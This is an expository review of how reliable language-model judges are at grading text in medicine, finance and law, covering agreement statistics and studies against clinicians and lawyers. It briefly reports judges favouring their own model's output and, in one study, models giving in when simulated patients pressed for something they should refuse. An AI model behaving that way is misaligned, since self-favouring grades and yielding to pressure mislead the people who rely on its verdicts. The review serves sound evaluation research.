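# How reliable language-model judges are in medicine, finance and law

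## How a language model is used as a judge in medicine, finance and law

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, used to evaluate text, usually text that another model produced. It scores the text, compares it with a second text, or checks it for a particular fault. Hospitals, banks, legal-technology firms and the builders of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) use LLM judges so that a physician, an analyst or a lawyer doesn't have to read every text. *Artificial Authority*, a review of such judges in healthcare, describes one that evaluated a summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes. Whether a judge's verdict can replace an expert's depends on the judge's task and on how people use the result.

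### What goes in and what comes out

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the procedure as a single line:

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the material to evaluate and C is the context (instructions, criteria and perhaps examples). The operator ⊕ joins them into one prompt, from which the language model P generates the evaluation E piece by piece. Because the verdict is generated text, software has to extract the score from it, and the same prompt can produce a different verdict on another run.

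The candidate is the text being evaluated, or the model that wrote it. A judge needs the candidate, usually the question it answers, and a criterion. The criterion is often a rubric, a written list of criteria that may carry different weights. Some judges also get a reference answer, which is known to be correct. The judge returns a score, a ranking or a label, and sometimes an explanation or suggestions for improving the text, as Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues note in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025).

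In medicine, *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of generative AI in global health, gave five model judges the same prompt. It contained the full rubric, an instruction not to let length or phrasing affect the scores, and four examples with human scores. Each judge returned scores on 11 dimensions with a brief justification.

In finance, the candidate may be a spreadsheet. *FrontierFinance* (2026) is a benchmark of 25 long tasks in which AI agents build financial models. One of these models, for Cisco's acquisition of Splunk, took a human expert 20 hours. The judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, works through an expert-written rubric category by category. It has one tool for reading Excel files and another for querying company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, so it can check a figure against a source.

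The legal example, which is worked through in numbers below, comes from *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), which collected questions that members of the public had put to South Korea's National Fire Agency. One person asked whether an open-air corridor affects the floor area used to decide if a storey counts as "windowless", a status that can oblige the owner to install sprinklers. The agency replied that the Building Act's definition applies and measures from the centrelines of the walls. This official reply is the reference answer. The judge is given the question, the reference answer and the candidate's answer, and must return only 1 if the candidate's answer is factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive, or 0 if not.

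Older automatic metrics such as ROUGE, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference, do poorly at this. When Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o were both given the relevant statutes, Qwen3-8B's answers overlapped more with the official replies (38.96 against 26.49 on one version of ROUGE). But the judge marked 17.95% of Qwen3-8B's answers correct and 58.97% of GPT-4o's. The judge was also GPT-4o, so the comparison is not quite neutral.

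### Three formats and their mistakes

In pointwise scoring, the judge gives one text a score on one criterion. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of scoring a radiology summary on whether it is succinct. Scales range from three points to a hundred. A wrong score overstates or understates the text's quality, and may lead a hospital to select an unfit model. A judge that is equally lenient to every candidate does less harm to a ranking, but it makes any fixed cutoff, such as "deploy whatever scores four or more", ineffective. Published medical studies use pointwise scoring far more than the other formats.

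In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two texts and picks the better one. For example, it might pick the better organised of two discharge summaries for the same patient. Some prompts allow a tie, and some separate "both good" from "both bad". A wrong verdict gives the win to the wrong model and misleads whoever is choosing between them. Even a correct verdict is only relative, so a dangerous summary can win if the other is worse. The format also gets expensive as the number of candidates grows, as Li, Akhtar and colleagues point out in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026). Ten candidates need ten pointwise scores per criterion but form 45 pairs.

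Pass-or-fail judging is closest to a safety check. For instance, the judge reads one section of a letter to a patient and reports whether it contains an error. A missed error may let harmful text reach the patient, while a false alarm takes up a clinician's time, and after enough false alarms the clinician stops trusting the judge. Because the two mistakes have such different consequences, it helps to measure them separately. Recall (also called sensitivity) is the share of real faults that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of faultless texts that it passes.

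Rubrics often mix the formats, with a yes-or-no verdict on each clause counting toward a total score. In *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal practice, some criteria award points only when the reasoning follows a set order. For example, a copyright answer must first establish that the images are protected works. A judge that misses a skipped step gives credit for a conclusion the answer hasn't justified.

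### What the verdict is for

The most familiar use of a language-model judge is scoring benchmarks. *PRBench* (2025) scores models on finance and law tasks with rubrics that experts wrote. Its legal criteria cover whether an answer identifies the right jurisdiction's law and applies it to the facts, and one of its financial criteria covers whether another professional could reproduce the work. Nobody acts on a single verdict in a benchmark, so errors matter mainly when they affect some models more than others. Pakull and colleagues accept that a judge known to be biased in one direction may still rank versions of a model consistently, provided that whoever publishes the scores also reports the bias.

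When a judge's verdicts are used to train a model, mistakes are harder to contain because the model learns the judge's errors along with its standards. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards whatever earned more. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, splits each interaction into rubric clauses. A judge returns 1 or 0 for every clause, and the system combines the weighted results into one reward, rescaled so that different rubrics remain comparable. *MetaRubric* (2026) documents a judging error called "vacuous credit", in which judges gave high scores on a criterion although the answer lacked the information or action it required. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with five different judges on medical and scientific rubrics, and the resulting scores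 varied substantially with the choice of judge alone. Averaging the judges did not beat using the best one.

A judge can also check live output, reading each text before a clinician or client relies on it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends that the judge handle routine assessment and pass uncertain or high-stakes cases to human experts. Individual verdicts matter in this use, because a fault the judge misses reaches the clinician or client unless human reviewers catch it independently. They can't do that if they see only the texts the judge flagged.

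The last use differs from the others because the text being evaluated describes a person, such as a patient's symptoms, a loan application or the facts of a criminal case, so an error directly affects that person. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) comes close to this use. It describes a model that predicts a sentence from the facts of a case. During training, a judge, Qwen3-32B, supplies part of the reward by checking whether the facts support each factor in the model's reasoning. The judge assesses the model's reasoning about the defendant, so evidence that it does this well does not show that a model can be trusted to assess the defendant.

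### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory, which developed in psychology and other social sciences, distinguishes reliability from validity. Chehbouni and colleagues link reliability to random error, which makes results inconsistent when the same procedure is repeated. Validity concerns systematic error, where scores may be consistent but fail to reflect what they are meant to measure. A judge that gives every discharge summary four out of five on every run is perfectly reliable, but a hospital could not use its scores to tell which summaries are clinically safe.

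In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model judges change their verdicts only when they should. Seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, before and after small edits to the claims. Some edits changed only features such as register or clause order, and should have left the verdict alone. Others changed what was claimed, for example by turning "may improve performance in this basin" into a statement about all basins, and human annotators confirmed that these edits changed the correct verdict. At settings where the judges were at least 90% stable under harmless edits, they kept their verdict after 94.5% of those edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. They were worse at noticing that a claim had become more confident than that it had become broader, which is worrying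 for medicine or law, where the word "may" can make an important difference. The experiment covers one narrow kind of judgment, though, and its results may not apply to a clinical rubric.

Most studies assess a judge's validity indirectly, by checking whether it agrees with human raters. This check depends on the quality of the human ratings, and Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers have often collected these using vague instructions and shifting definitions. Agreement between models is even weaker evidence. Li and colleagues warn that a judge and a candidate from the same model family share knowledge gaps, so the judge may approve the candidate's errors.

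### Measuring agreement

Two raters who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the texts. Chance-corrected coefficients try to discount this. Let p be the share of texts on which judge and human agree, j the share that the judge passes and h the share that the human passes. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, set out both formulas for a two-by-two table, which in this notation are:

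Cohen's κ = (p − e) / (1 − e), where e = j·h + (1 − j)(1 − h)

Gwet's AC1 = (p − g) / (1 − g), where g = 2q(1 − q) and q = (j + h) / 2

Both measures divide the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was achievable, and differ only in how they define chance agreement. Kappa's term e is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same pass rate but gave verdicts at random. It approaches 1 when nearly all texts pass, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. The statistician Kilem Gwet, a co-author of the 2013 comparison, reasoned instead that raters guess only on items they are unsure how to classify. His term g is never more than 0.5, and it shrinks as the verdicts concentrate in one category.

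Kappa and AC1 can differ widely on the same ratings. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or communities. The evaluators classified 53, 57 and 51 of the trials as randomising individuals. Kappa was 0.042 and AC1 was 0.881.

AC2 is a version of AC1 for ordered scores that gives partial credit for near misses. On a four-point scale, a judge that gives a 3 where the human gives a 4 gets two thirds of full credit under linear weights and eight ninths under quadratic weights. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected coefficient, can also account for the distance between scores. For numerical scores, many medical studies report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts rather than from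 the raters. The ICC falls when the texts are similar in quality, even if the raters are just as careful. Some versions also ignore constant offsets, so they don't penalize a judge that always scores one point too high.

The choice of agreement measure changes the apparent result a great deal. Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested judges for Bloomberg Law's search and answer systems, using relevance scores from 1 to 4. One set of GPT-4o verdicts matched the human scores exactly 56% of the time. The same verdicts gave a kappa of 0.35, an alpha of 0.70, and an AC2 of 0.63 or 0.78 depending on the weights.

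Readers often translate such numbers into words with a scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and anything higher is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch conceded that the cut-offs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. They devised the scale for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls it inappropriate for AC1. Researchers including Pakull and colleagues still apply it to AC1.

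### A real table from fire-safety law

Chae and colleagues compared their judge with human raters on answers that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had written to the fire-safety questions.

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

Agreement is 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3%. For kappa, chance agreement is 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280 = 0.553, so κ = (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) ≈ 0.74. For AC1, q is 0.6705 and chance agreement is 0.442, which gives about 0.79. The two coefficients are similar when verdicts are this mixed.

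They don't show the direction of the errors. The judge rejected 15% of correct answers (10.8 of every 72) and passed about 3% of wrong ones (0.9 of every 28). Chae and colleagues found that it tended to mark answers down for giving more detail than a terse official reply. This strictness is tolerable when screening legal advice, but in a benchmark it lowers the candidate's score from 72.0% to 62.1%.

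If the two kinds of disagreement were swapped, the judge alone would mark 10.8% of answers correct and the humans alone would mark 0.9% correct. Kappa and AC1 would not change, because both formulas treat the raters symmetrically, but this judge would pass about 28% of the wrong answers.

Two of the paper's authors did the human rating. They had no specialised legal training, but they had the official reply and the relevant statutes in front of them, and they agreed well with each other (κ = 0.88). The table therefore shows how closely a judge agrees with careful lay readers who have the official reply, but not how it would compare with a fire-safety lawyer who doesn't have it.

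### When almost every text passes

Serious faults are often rare in the texts that a deployed judge reads, and rarity is where the coefficients come apart. Take an invented case of 100 patient letters:

| | Human: pass | Human: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 94 | 3 | 97 |
| Judge: fail | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 97 | 3 | 100 |

The judge and the human agree on 94% of the letters. Kappa's chance term is 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.9418, slightly above the observed agreement, so kappa is about −0.03. AC1's chance term is only 0.0582, so AC1 is about 0.94. By AC1 the judge looks excellent, even though it missed every letter that the human failed. A program that approved all 100 letters without reading them would get an even higher AC1 of 0.97.

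For a safety check, the low kappa is a more useful warning than AC1 because the rare category is the one that matters, although statisticians usually treat kappa's behaviour here as a paradox and AC1 as the solution. But kappa cannot show whether a judge misses faults or reports ones that don't exist. Three faulty letters are also too few to draw a firm conclusion, since a judge that catches half of all faults would miss three in a row one time in eight.

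Pakull and colleagues found the same problem in real letters to cancer patients. Across their judges, the median AC1 for error detection was about 0.84, while recall ranged from 0.13 to 0.90. The judge with the highest recall had the lowest AC1, 0.517, because it raised so many false alarms. A hospital choosing by AC1 would have rejected the judge that caught the most errors, but choosing by recall would have given its clinicians many unnecessary checks. No single coefficient is enough to choose a judge, so the choice should take into account recall, specificity and the number of faulty texts used in the test.

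## Studies comparing judges with clinicians

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 agreed with dietitians on 64% of pairwise comparisons and with clinical psychologists on 60%. Dietitians agreed with each other on 75%, and clinical psychologists on 72%.

Most later studies keep this design and compare the judge's agreement with the clinicians to the clinicians' agreement with one another, which is the human baseline. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, which reviewed 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement in many settings, but also large differences by task, rubric and model, which matter more to a hospital than the average does.

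### Checking text against a record

Some of the closest agreement between judges and clinicians has been on summaries of patient records. *Artificial Authority* describes a 2025 study by Croxford and colleagues that scored summaries on nine attributes, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an ICC of 0.818 with the clinicians (95% confidence interval 0.772 to 0.854), and the median difference between its scores and theirs was zero. Judges that reasoned step by step, or that had extra training on instructions, did better than a committee of models. Adding worked examples to the prompt made GPT-4o worse.

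VeriFact, a system by Chung and colleagues covered in the same review, checks individual statements. It splits the account of a hospital stay into sentences or single claims, retrieves related facts from the patient's record, and uses a judge to decide whether the record supports each one. To test it, three clinicians labelled 13,290 statements about 100 patients, which took 1,618 hours, or about seven minutes of clinician time per statement. VeriFact matched the clinicians' labels on 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of single claims. Agreement among the clinicians ranged from 66.6%, on sentences that clinicians had written, to 88.5%, on single claims from model-written text. VeriFact often marked clinicians' own statements as unsupported because clinicians mention things that aren't in the record, so a statement marked as unsupported may still be true of the patient.

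In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on 1,285 exchanges between 112 surgical patients at two Mayo Clinic sites and a virtual assistant. The assistant answers questions about matters such as fasting, medication and recovery. Two physicians independently sorted each exchange into one of four categories, based on whether the question was within the assistant's scope and whether the assistant handled it properly. They settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician's help where necessary. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the same steps and could consult approved clinical guidance. It chose the physicians' category in 93.1% of exchanges (κ = 0.852). The team refined the judge's prompt on 132 simulated questions and froze it before testing it on these exchanges.

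If the four categories are reduced to good and faulty answers, the judge caught 322 of the 357 answers the physicians had faulted and passed the other 35. It also flagged 50 of the 928 good ones. A clinic whose physicians read only the flagged answers would read 372 exchanges instead of 1,285 but miss about a tenth of the faulty answers. In 30 of the 35 misses, the patient had asked something the assistant was supposed to handle. Collaco and colleagues found no significant imbalance between the two kinds of error (p = 0.11), but their test gives needless flags and missed faults equal weight. The judge and the assistant both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the model was evaluating its own output.

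### Scoring open answers

Medical advice in free text is harder to score because there may be many acceptable answers. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, uses GPT-4.1 to decide whether an answer meets criteria that physicians wrote. OpenAI engaged 262 physicians for the benchmark. It also released a set of 29,511 pairs of answers and criteria for validating such judges. For each pair, two to five physicians marked whether the answer met the criterion. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a family of medical models, also uses this set.

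Li and colleagues measure agreement with macro F1. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of a rater's "met" verdicts that the reference confirms. Macro F1 averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. Random guessing that gives each verdict as often as the reference does would score 0.5. Li and colleagues report scores of 0.572 to 0.706 between models and physicians, and 0.569 to 0.730 between physicians. The models agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, but the lowest scores in both comparisons were not far above random guessing.

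*MeditronFO* shows that this is weak evidence that the scores themselves are accurate. Its judge, Google's Gemma-4-31B, reached 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians. But its scores for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, were 6.9 points above OpenAI's published score on the full benchmark, 11.6 points above on the hard subset, and 6.4 points below on the subset of criteria that physicians had agreed on. Differences in how the two teams ran gpt-oss-120b may explain some of the gap, but no single correction would remove it, because the judge's scores were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than OpenAI's. For this reason, *MeditronFO* only compares models graded by the same judge.

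MedHELM, a suite of 35 medical benchmarks led by researchers at Stanford, uses a jury of three language models to score its open-ended tasks. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each rate an answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the jury's score is the mean of the nine ratings. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared the jury's scores with ratings by 20 clinicians on 56 answers, with at least two clinicians per answer. The jury's intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) with the clinicians was 0.47, and the average ICC between clinicians was 0.43.

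The data don't support Bedi and colleagues' conclusion that the jury agrees with clinicians better than clinicians agree with each other. The jury's confidence interval, 0.10 to 0.69, contains the clinicians' interval of 0.295 to 0.585. The jury scored higher than the clinicians on answers to patients' questions (0.625 against 0.520) but lower on clinical notes (0.305 against 0.458), where even ROUGE, a word-overlap metric, scored 0.445. Two technical choices also make the figures look better. The researchers put every rater's scores on a common scale, so a jury that was uniformly too generous would not be penalized. They also used a version of the ICC that describes the average of two raters. Dividing that ICC by two minus itself gives the value for a single rater, which is about 0.31 for the jury and 0.27 for the clinicians.

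### Weaker results in 2026

Two studies published in July 2026 were less encouraging, according to the summary by Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI Consilium*. In the global-health study described earlier, by Williams and colleagues, even the best of the five judges reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of the eleven criteria, and combining the judges into a jury helped little. Shi and colleagues had more than 400 physicians at several centres rate model answers to real, de-identified cases. Matched AI evaluators gave ratings that differed substantially from the physicians'. With so many physicians, a few eccentric raters probably do not explain the gap.

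A hospital choosing between products may care more about their ranking than their scores. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists and three language-model judges made the same head-to-head comparisons. The judges generally picked the same winner as the specialists but ranked the other tools differently, so they would be a poor guide to the runner-up for a buyer who could not afford the winner. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, averaged 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which showed marked self-preference. The judges also reported wider winning margins than the specialists did.

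*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative comparison because it covers five kinds of clinical reasoning and has a physician baseline for each. The researchers collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given in earlier studies, and had eight models apply the same rubrics. A model counted as agreeing with the physicians if its score was within one point of theirs on a diagnostic accuracy scale from 0 to 5, or within 10% of the maximum on the other rubrics.

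| Task | Best of three commercial judges | Physicians with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in consultation notes | Claude Opus 4.6, 82% | 77% |
| Diagnoses of real emergency patients | Claude Opus 4.6, 91% | 88% |
| Diagnostic reasoning on a 19-point rubric | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 68% | 67% |
| Diagnoses for difficult published cases | GPT-5, 87% | 92% |
| Management decisions | Claude Opus 4.6, 84% | 95% |

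The table shows only the best judge for each task, so it overstates the performance a hospital could expect, since the hospital would have to choose a judge beforehand. On the 19-point rubric, Gemini reached 68%, GPT-5 30% and Claude 28%. No judge was consistently stricter or more lenient than the physicians. Claude's average score, for example, was 17 percentage points below the physicians' on the published cases and 4 points above theirs on the emergency patients.

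Buckley and colleagues then trained a smaller open model, Qwen3-32B, on physicians' scores from 2 to 46 cases per task. Its agreement with the physicians rose from 46% to 61% on the 19-point rubric and from 82% to 92% on the published cases. Putting five scored examples in the prompt did not reliably match these gains, and on consultation notes it lowered agreement from 76% to 67%. The gains from training suggest that the physicians applied standards that were not in the written rubrics. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that the trained judge inherits the physician panel's preferences and biases.

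Judges can differ as much from one another as from clinicians. In *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) gave two judges the same rubric and the same 160 answers about choosing devices for blood-vessel procedures. The intraclass correlation (ICC) between the judges was 0.153. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Gemini 1.5 Pro 431 of 480 points, close behind the leaders, while GPT-4o gave it 273, the lowest score of the four models.

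Much of the gap came from answers in which Gemini 1.5 Pro addressed the wrong case, and Dinc and Ardic confirmed 15 such errors. Claude gave partial credit for competent reasoning about a different patient, while GPT-4o gave scores close to zero on several criteria. GPT-4o's approach seems safer, because advice about the wrong case doesn't help the patient. But Dinc and Ardic arrived at this explanation after seeing the scores, and they deliberately left out human scoring, so their experiment can't show which judge was more accurate. The uniformly high scores of the two strongest candidates also contributed to the low ICC.

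*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of physician labels on short answers. Five models each answered 3,800 fill-in-the-blank questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Ten physicians divided up the rating, with all ten covering a common core of 200 questions, while nine model judges rated all the answers. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' consensus, compared with 0.709 for a physician. That is a good result, but four of the five answering models, when used as judges, rated their own answers more favourably than unrelated judges did.

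### Why documentation is easier to judge than diagnosis

Li and colleagues grouped published agreement figures by task. The figures ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation, 0.64 to 0.79 for semi-structured assessments and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. This order is plausible, but the size of the gaps means little because the groups mix statistics that don't share a scale. For example, the complex reasoning group includes both MedHELM's ICC and HealthBench's F1.

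When a judge evaluates clinical documentation, it can usually check the text against the patient's record. Two careful readers of that record should agree, for example, on whether it lists warfarin among the patient's drugs. No such source settles whether a pulmonary embolism belonged second or fourth on a list of possible diagnoses, so the judge has to weigh the findings as a physician would. Physicians weigh those findings differently, which makes their ratings a less stable standard for comparison and lowers the judge's agreement with them even if it reasons well.

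A diagnosis is easy to judge once the right answer is known, as this account predicts. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a judge compared an agent's or a physician's diagnosis with the established one, and a board-certified physician agreed with its verdict in 96.5% of 200 cases. The disagreements were mostly about how specific a diagnosis had to be, such as "pneumonia" versus "possible lung infection or tumor progression". *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used GPT-5.1 for even narrower tasks, including extracting diagnoses from a text and finding a diagnosis's position in a list. Each of its judges reached an F1 of at least 0.97 against one clinician. Agreement was also high, at 91%, for the emergency diagnoses in Buckley and colleagues' study.

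Documentation is hard to judge when the task is to rate its quality. MedHELM's jury did worse on clinical notes than on patients' questions because it was rating qualities such as completeness and clarity on a five-point scale. So the division between documentation and diagnosis partly reflects the division between checking a fact and rating quality.

Judges also seem better at checking what a text contains than at noticing what is missing. In a study by Diekmann and colleagues, which *Artificial Authority* also reviews, three experts and five open models each applied the same labels to 1,080 answers to patients' questions. On average, the judges matched the experts on 97.6% of answers when labelling agreement with scientific consensus, but on 68.2% for missing content and 70.0% for the extent of possible harm. The 97.6% is partly due to how few answers contradicted the consensus. But the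 judges weren't just approving everything, because they caught almost all of 35 plausible answers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. A judge must work out what a complete answer would contain to find a gap, and must predict what a patient might do to rate harm.

An ophthalmology study, *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, found a similar split on 640 ratings. For accuracy, the judge's kappa with a senior ophthalmologist was 0.788, compared with 0.664 between the ophthalmologist and a resident. For completeness, the judge's kappa was 0.436, below the two doctors' 0.572. Empathy was the worst criterion for Diekmann and colleagues' judges, at 48.6%, but this judge's kappa for empathy was 0.791, compared with 0.650 between the doctors. The difficulty of a criterion therefore depends on the judge and the wording as well as the concept.

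Criteria that combine several questions are hard to score consistently. Bokov and colleagues calibrated a judge, GPT-OSS-120B, on ratings by six physicians, using a scale from 0 to 3. On cases not used for calibration, its average error, including penalties, was 0.63 points for factual grounding, 0.50 for the management plan and 1.67 for the final clinical conclusion. A program that always answered 1.5 would be off by at most 1.5 points. The clinical conclusion criterion covers whether the conclusion is clear, matches the reference diagnosis, is supported by evidence and expresses the right amount of uncertainty. When a conclusion meets some of these requirements but not others, its score depends on which one the rater weighs most heavily.

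### Whether matching the clinicians is enough

Where clinicians often disagree, researchers tend to treat their level of agreement as the standard a judge has to meet. Li and colleagues say that disagreement among experts limits what a judge can achieve, and Bedi and colleagues propose replacing clinician raters with their jury because its ICC was higher than the clinicians'. This standard has some merit, because when two competent physicians disagree about an answer, no verdict can satisfy both. A hospital that relies on one physician's review also already accepts that much disagreement.

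A judge can agree with clinicians more than they agree with each other, as the ophthalmology judge did with each doctor on accuracy. This can happen when individual raters make scattered mistakes that the judge avoids. A judge can also appear to beat clinicians while being less accurate than they are, if researchers compare it with the clinicians' combined verdict.

Suppose three physicians each give the right yes-or-no verdict 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers. Their majority verdict is right 97.2% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least two of them err. A judge that is right 85% of the time then agrees with the majority on 0.85 × 0.972 + 0.15 × 0.028 = 83% of answers. Because 83% is higher than the 82% agreement between physicians, the judge seems to outperform them, even though it makes 50%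 more mistakes than any one of them.

In Philipp and colleagues' data, the choice of baseline determines whether Gemini 3 Flash scores above or below the physicians. The average kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.612, but the kappa between a physician and the consensus of the others was 0.709. Gemini 3 Flash, at 0.694, is well above the first figure and slightly below the second. MedHELM compared its jury with the clinicians' average but compared the clinicians only with one another in pairs, which favours the jury. HealthBench's method is fairer because it scores both models and physicians against individual physicians' labels.

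Even a fair baseline counts all mistakes equally, however serious they are. In an invented set of 200 letters to patients, 20 contain an error, with a senior physician's reading as the reference. A colleague and a language-model judge each miss four of the errors and wrongly flag four good letters. The colleague's misses are all misspelt clinic names, while the judge's are all wrong doses of a blood thinner. Both agree with the senior physician on 96% of letters, with a kappa of 0.78, and they have the same recall and specificity. The danger of relying on the judge becomes clear only when someone reads the letters it missed.

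Some evidence suggests that judges tend to be too lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) examined whether models expressed appropriate uncertainty when a question left out something important. Two independent clinicians agreed only moderately on 50 answers (κ = 0.47), so the human baseline was easy to reach. GPT-5.5 differed from the stricter clinician on 17 answers and was more lenient on 16 of them. The other three judges, versions of Claude Opus, Gemini and Grok, were also more lenient in most of their disagreements with that clinician. Adding judges with the same bias can't correct it. However, the sample is small, and the stricter clinician may have been too strict. Only GPT-5.5 was also clearly more lenient than the other clinician.

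A jury of models can miss a category that one of its members detects. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients press a model for something it should refuse. Two physicians and a jury of three judges labelled 95 of the conversations. The jury agreed almost perfectly with each physician on whether the model had given in (kappa 0.957 and 0.936). But it never labelled a conversation as avoidance, as the physicians sometimes did. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had used that label for 7.4% of conversations, which was within the physicians' range, but the other two outvoted it every time. The jury labelled more conversations as appropriate refusals than either physician did, so it probably counted some evasive replies as appropriate refusals.

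Philipp and colleagues let every rater abstain for lack of expertise, and the physicians did so more often on questions they found harder. Seven of the nine judges abstained in at most 0.51% of their ratings, and two of the strongest never did. A judge that always gives a definite verdict can't pass uncertain cases to a clinician, which affects any plan that relies on it to do so. Judges might flag such cases if specifically asked to, but the rubric already let them abstain.

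Finally, clinicians and judges may agree because they use the same flawed rubric. Buckley and colleagues used their trained judge to score GPT-5 on cases cut off after the first few words. Given 50 tokens or fewer, about 40 words of a presentation that typically runs to 1,080, GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in a list of ten for 42% of the difficult published cases, but ranked it first in only 12%. With the same amount of text, it earned at least 80% of the available points on four of five questions about management decisions. Buckley and colleagues suspect that the rubrics reward good guesses and don't test whether a model revises its opinion as new findings arrive. Comparing the judge with physicians could not have revealed this weakness, because the physicians had scored with the same rubrics.

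## Studies comparing judges with lawyers

Like clinicians, legal experts often disagree when they grade the same answer. In a 2024 German study by Hufeld, 23 graders marked 15 beginners' law exams on a scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. The highest and lowest marks for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42% of marks fell within one point of the answer's mean. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) describe this study in *BenGER*, a benchmark of German legal reasoning, and conclude that a legal grade is better treated as a range of plausible expert judgments than as a single true value.

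### Why legal answers are hard to grade

Some of this disagreement arises because a statute or contract clause can support more than one reading, so a lawyer may deserve full credit for a conclusion that another lawyer would reject. For the short questions in their benchmark, Nagl and colleagues tell the judge that the reference solution is only a guide and that defensible alternatives can earn full or nearly full points. The judge then has to decide which alternatives are defensible, and lawyers often disagree about that.

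Graders give credit for the reasoning as well as the result. In a German law exam, a solution must name the rule, define its elements, apply each element to the facts and only then state the outcome. BenGER's rubric gives 20 of 100 points to the outcome and most of the rest to the reasoning.

A correct outcome is weak evidence of good reasoning. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked GPT-5.4 to predict how the European Court of Human Rights had ruled in recent cases on freedom of expression. It was right in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on the prompt, but always predicting a violation would have been right in 77%. Law students' ratings of how fully the model had reasoned had almost no correlation with whether its prediction was right (r = 0.08).

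Standards also differ between legal systems, so PRBench has a criterion for identifying the right jurisdiction. German law students state the conclusion last, while German courts state it first, and common-law lawyers argue largely from precedent. A language-model judge that agrees with German graders may therefore do badly at grading English or Brazilian answers.

### Splitting an answer into points

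Asking the judge smaller questions can make grading easier. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), of Amazon Web Services and the legal-technology firm Robin AI, first asked four lawyers how they review an answer about a contract. The lawyers said they check each assertion, then search the contract for anything the answer left out.

LeMAJ imitates this process. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, receives the contract, the question and the answer, but needs no reference answer. It splits the answer into "legal data points", which are self-contained pieces of information. It labels a point incorrect if it contains a factual error or an invention, irrelevant if it is true but doesn't help answer the question, and correct otherwise. Finally, it adds any important points that the answer omitted and labels them missing. If C, I, R and M are the numbers of correct,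 incorrect, irrelevant and missing points, the scores are:

Correctness = C / (C + I)

Precision = C / (C + R)

Recall = C / (C + M)

F1 = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall)

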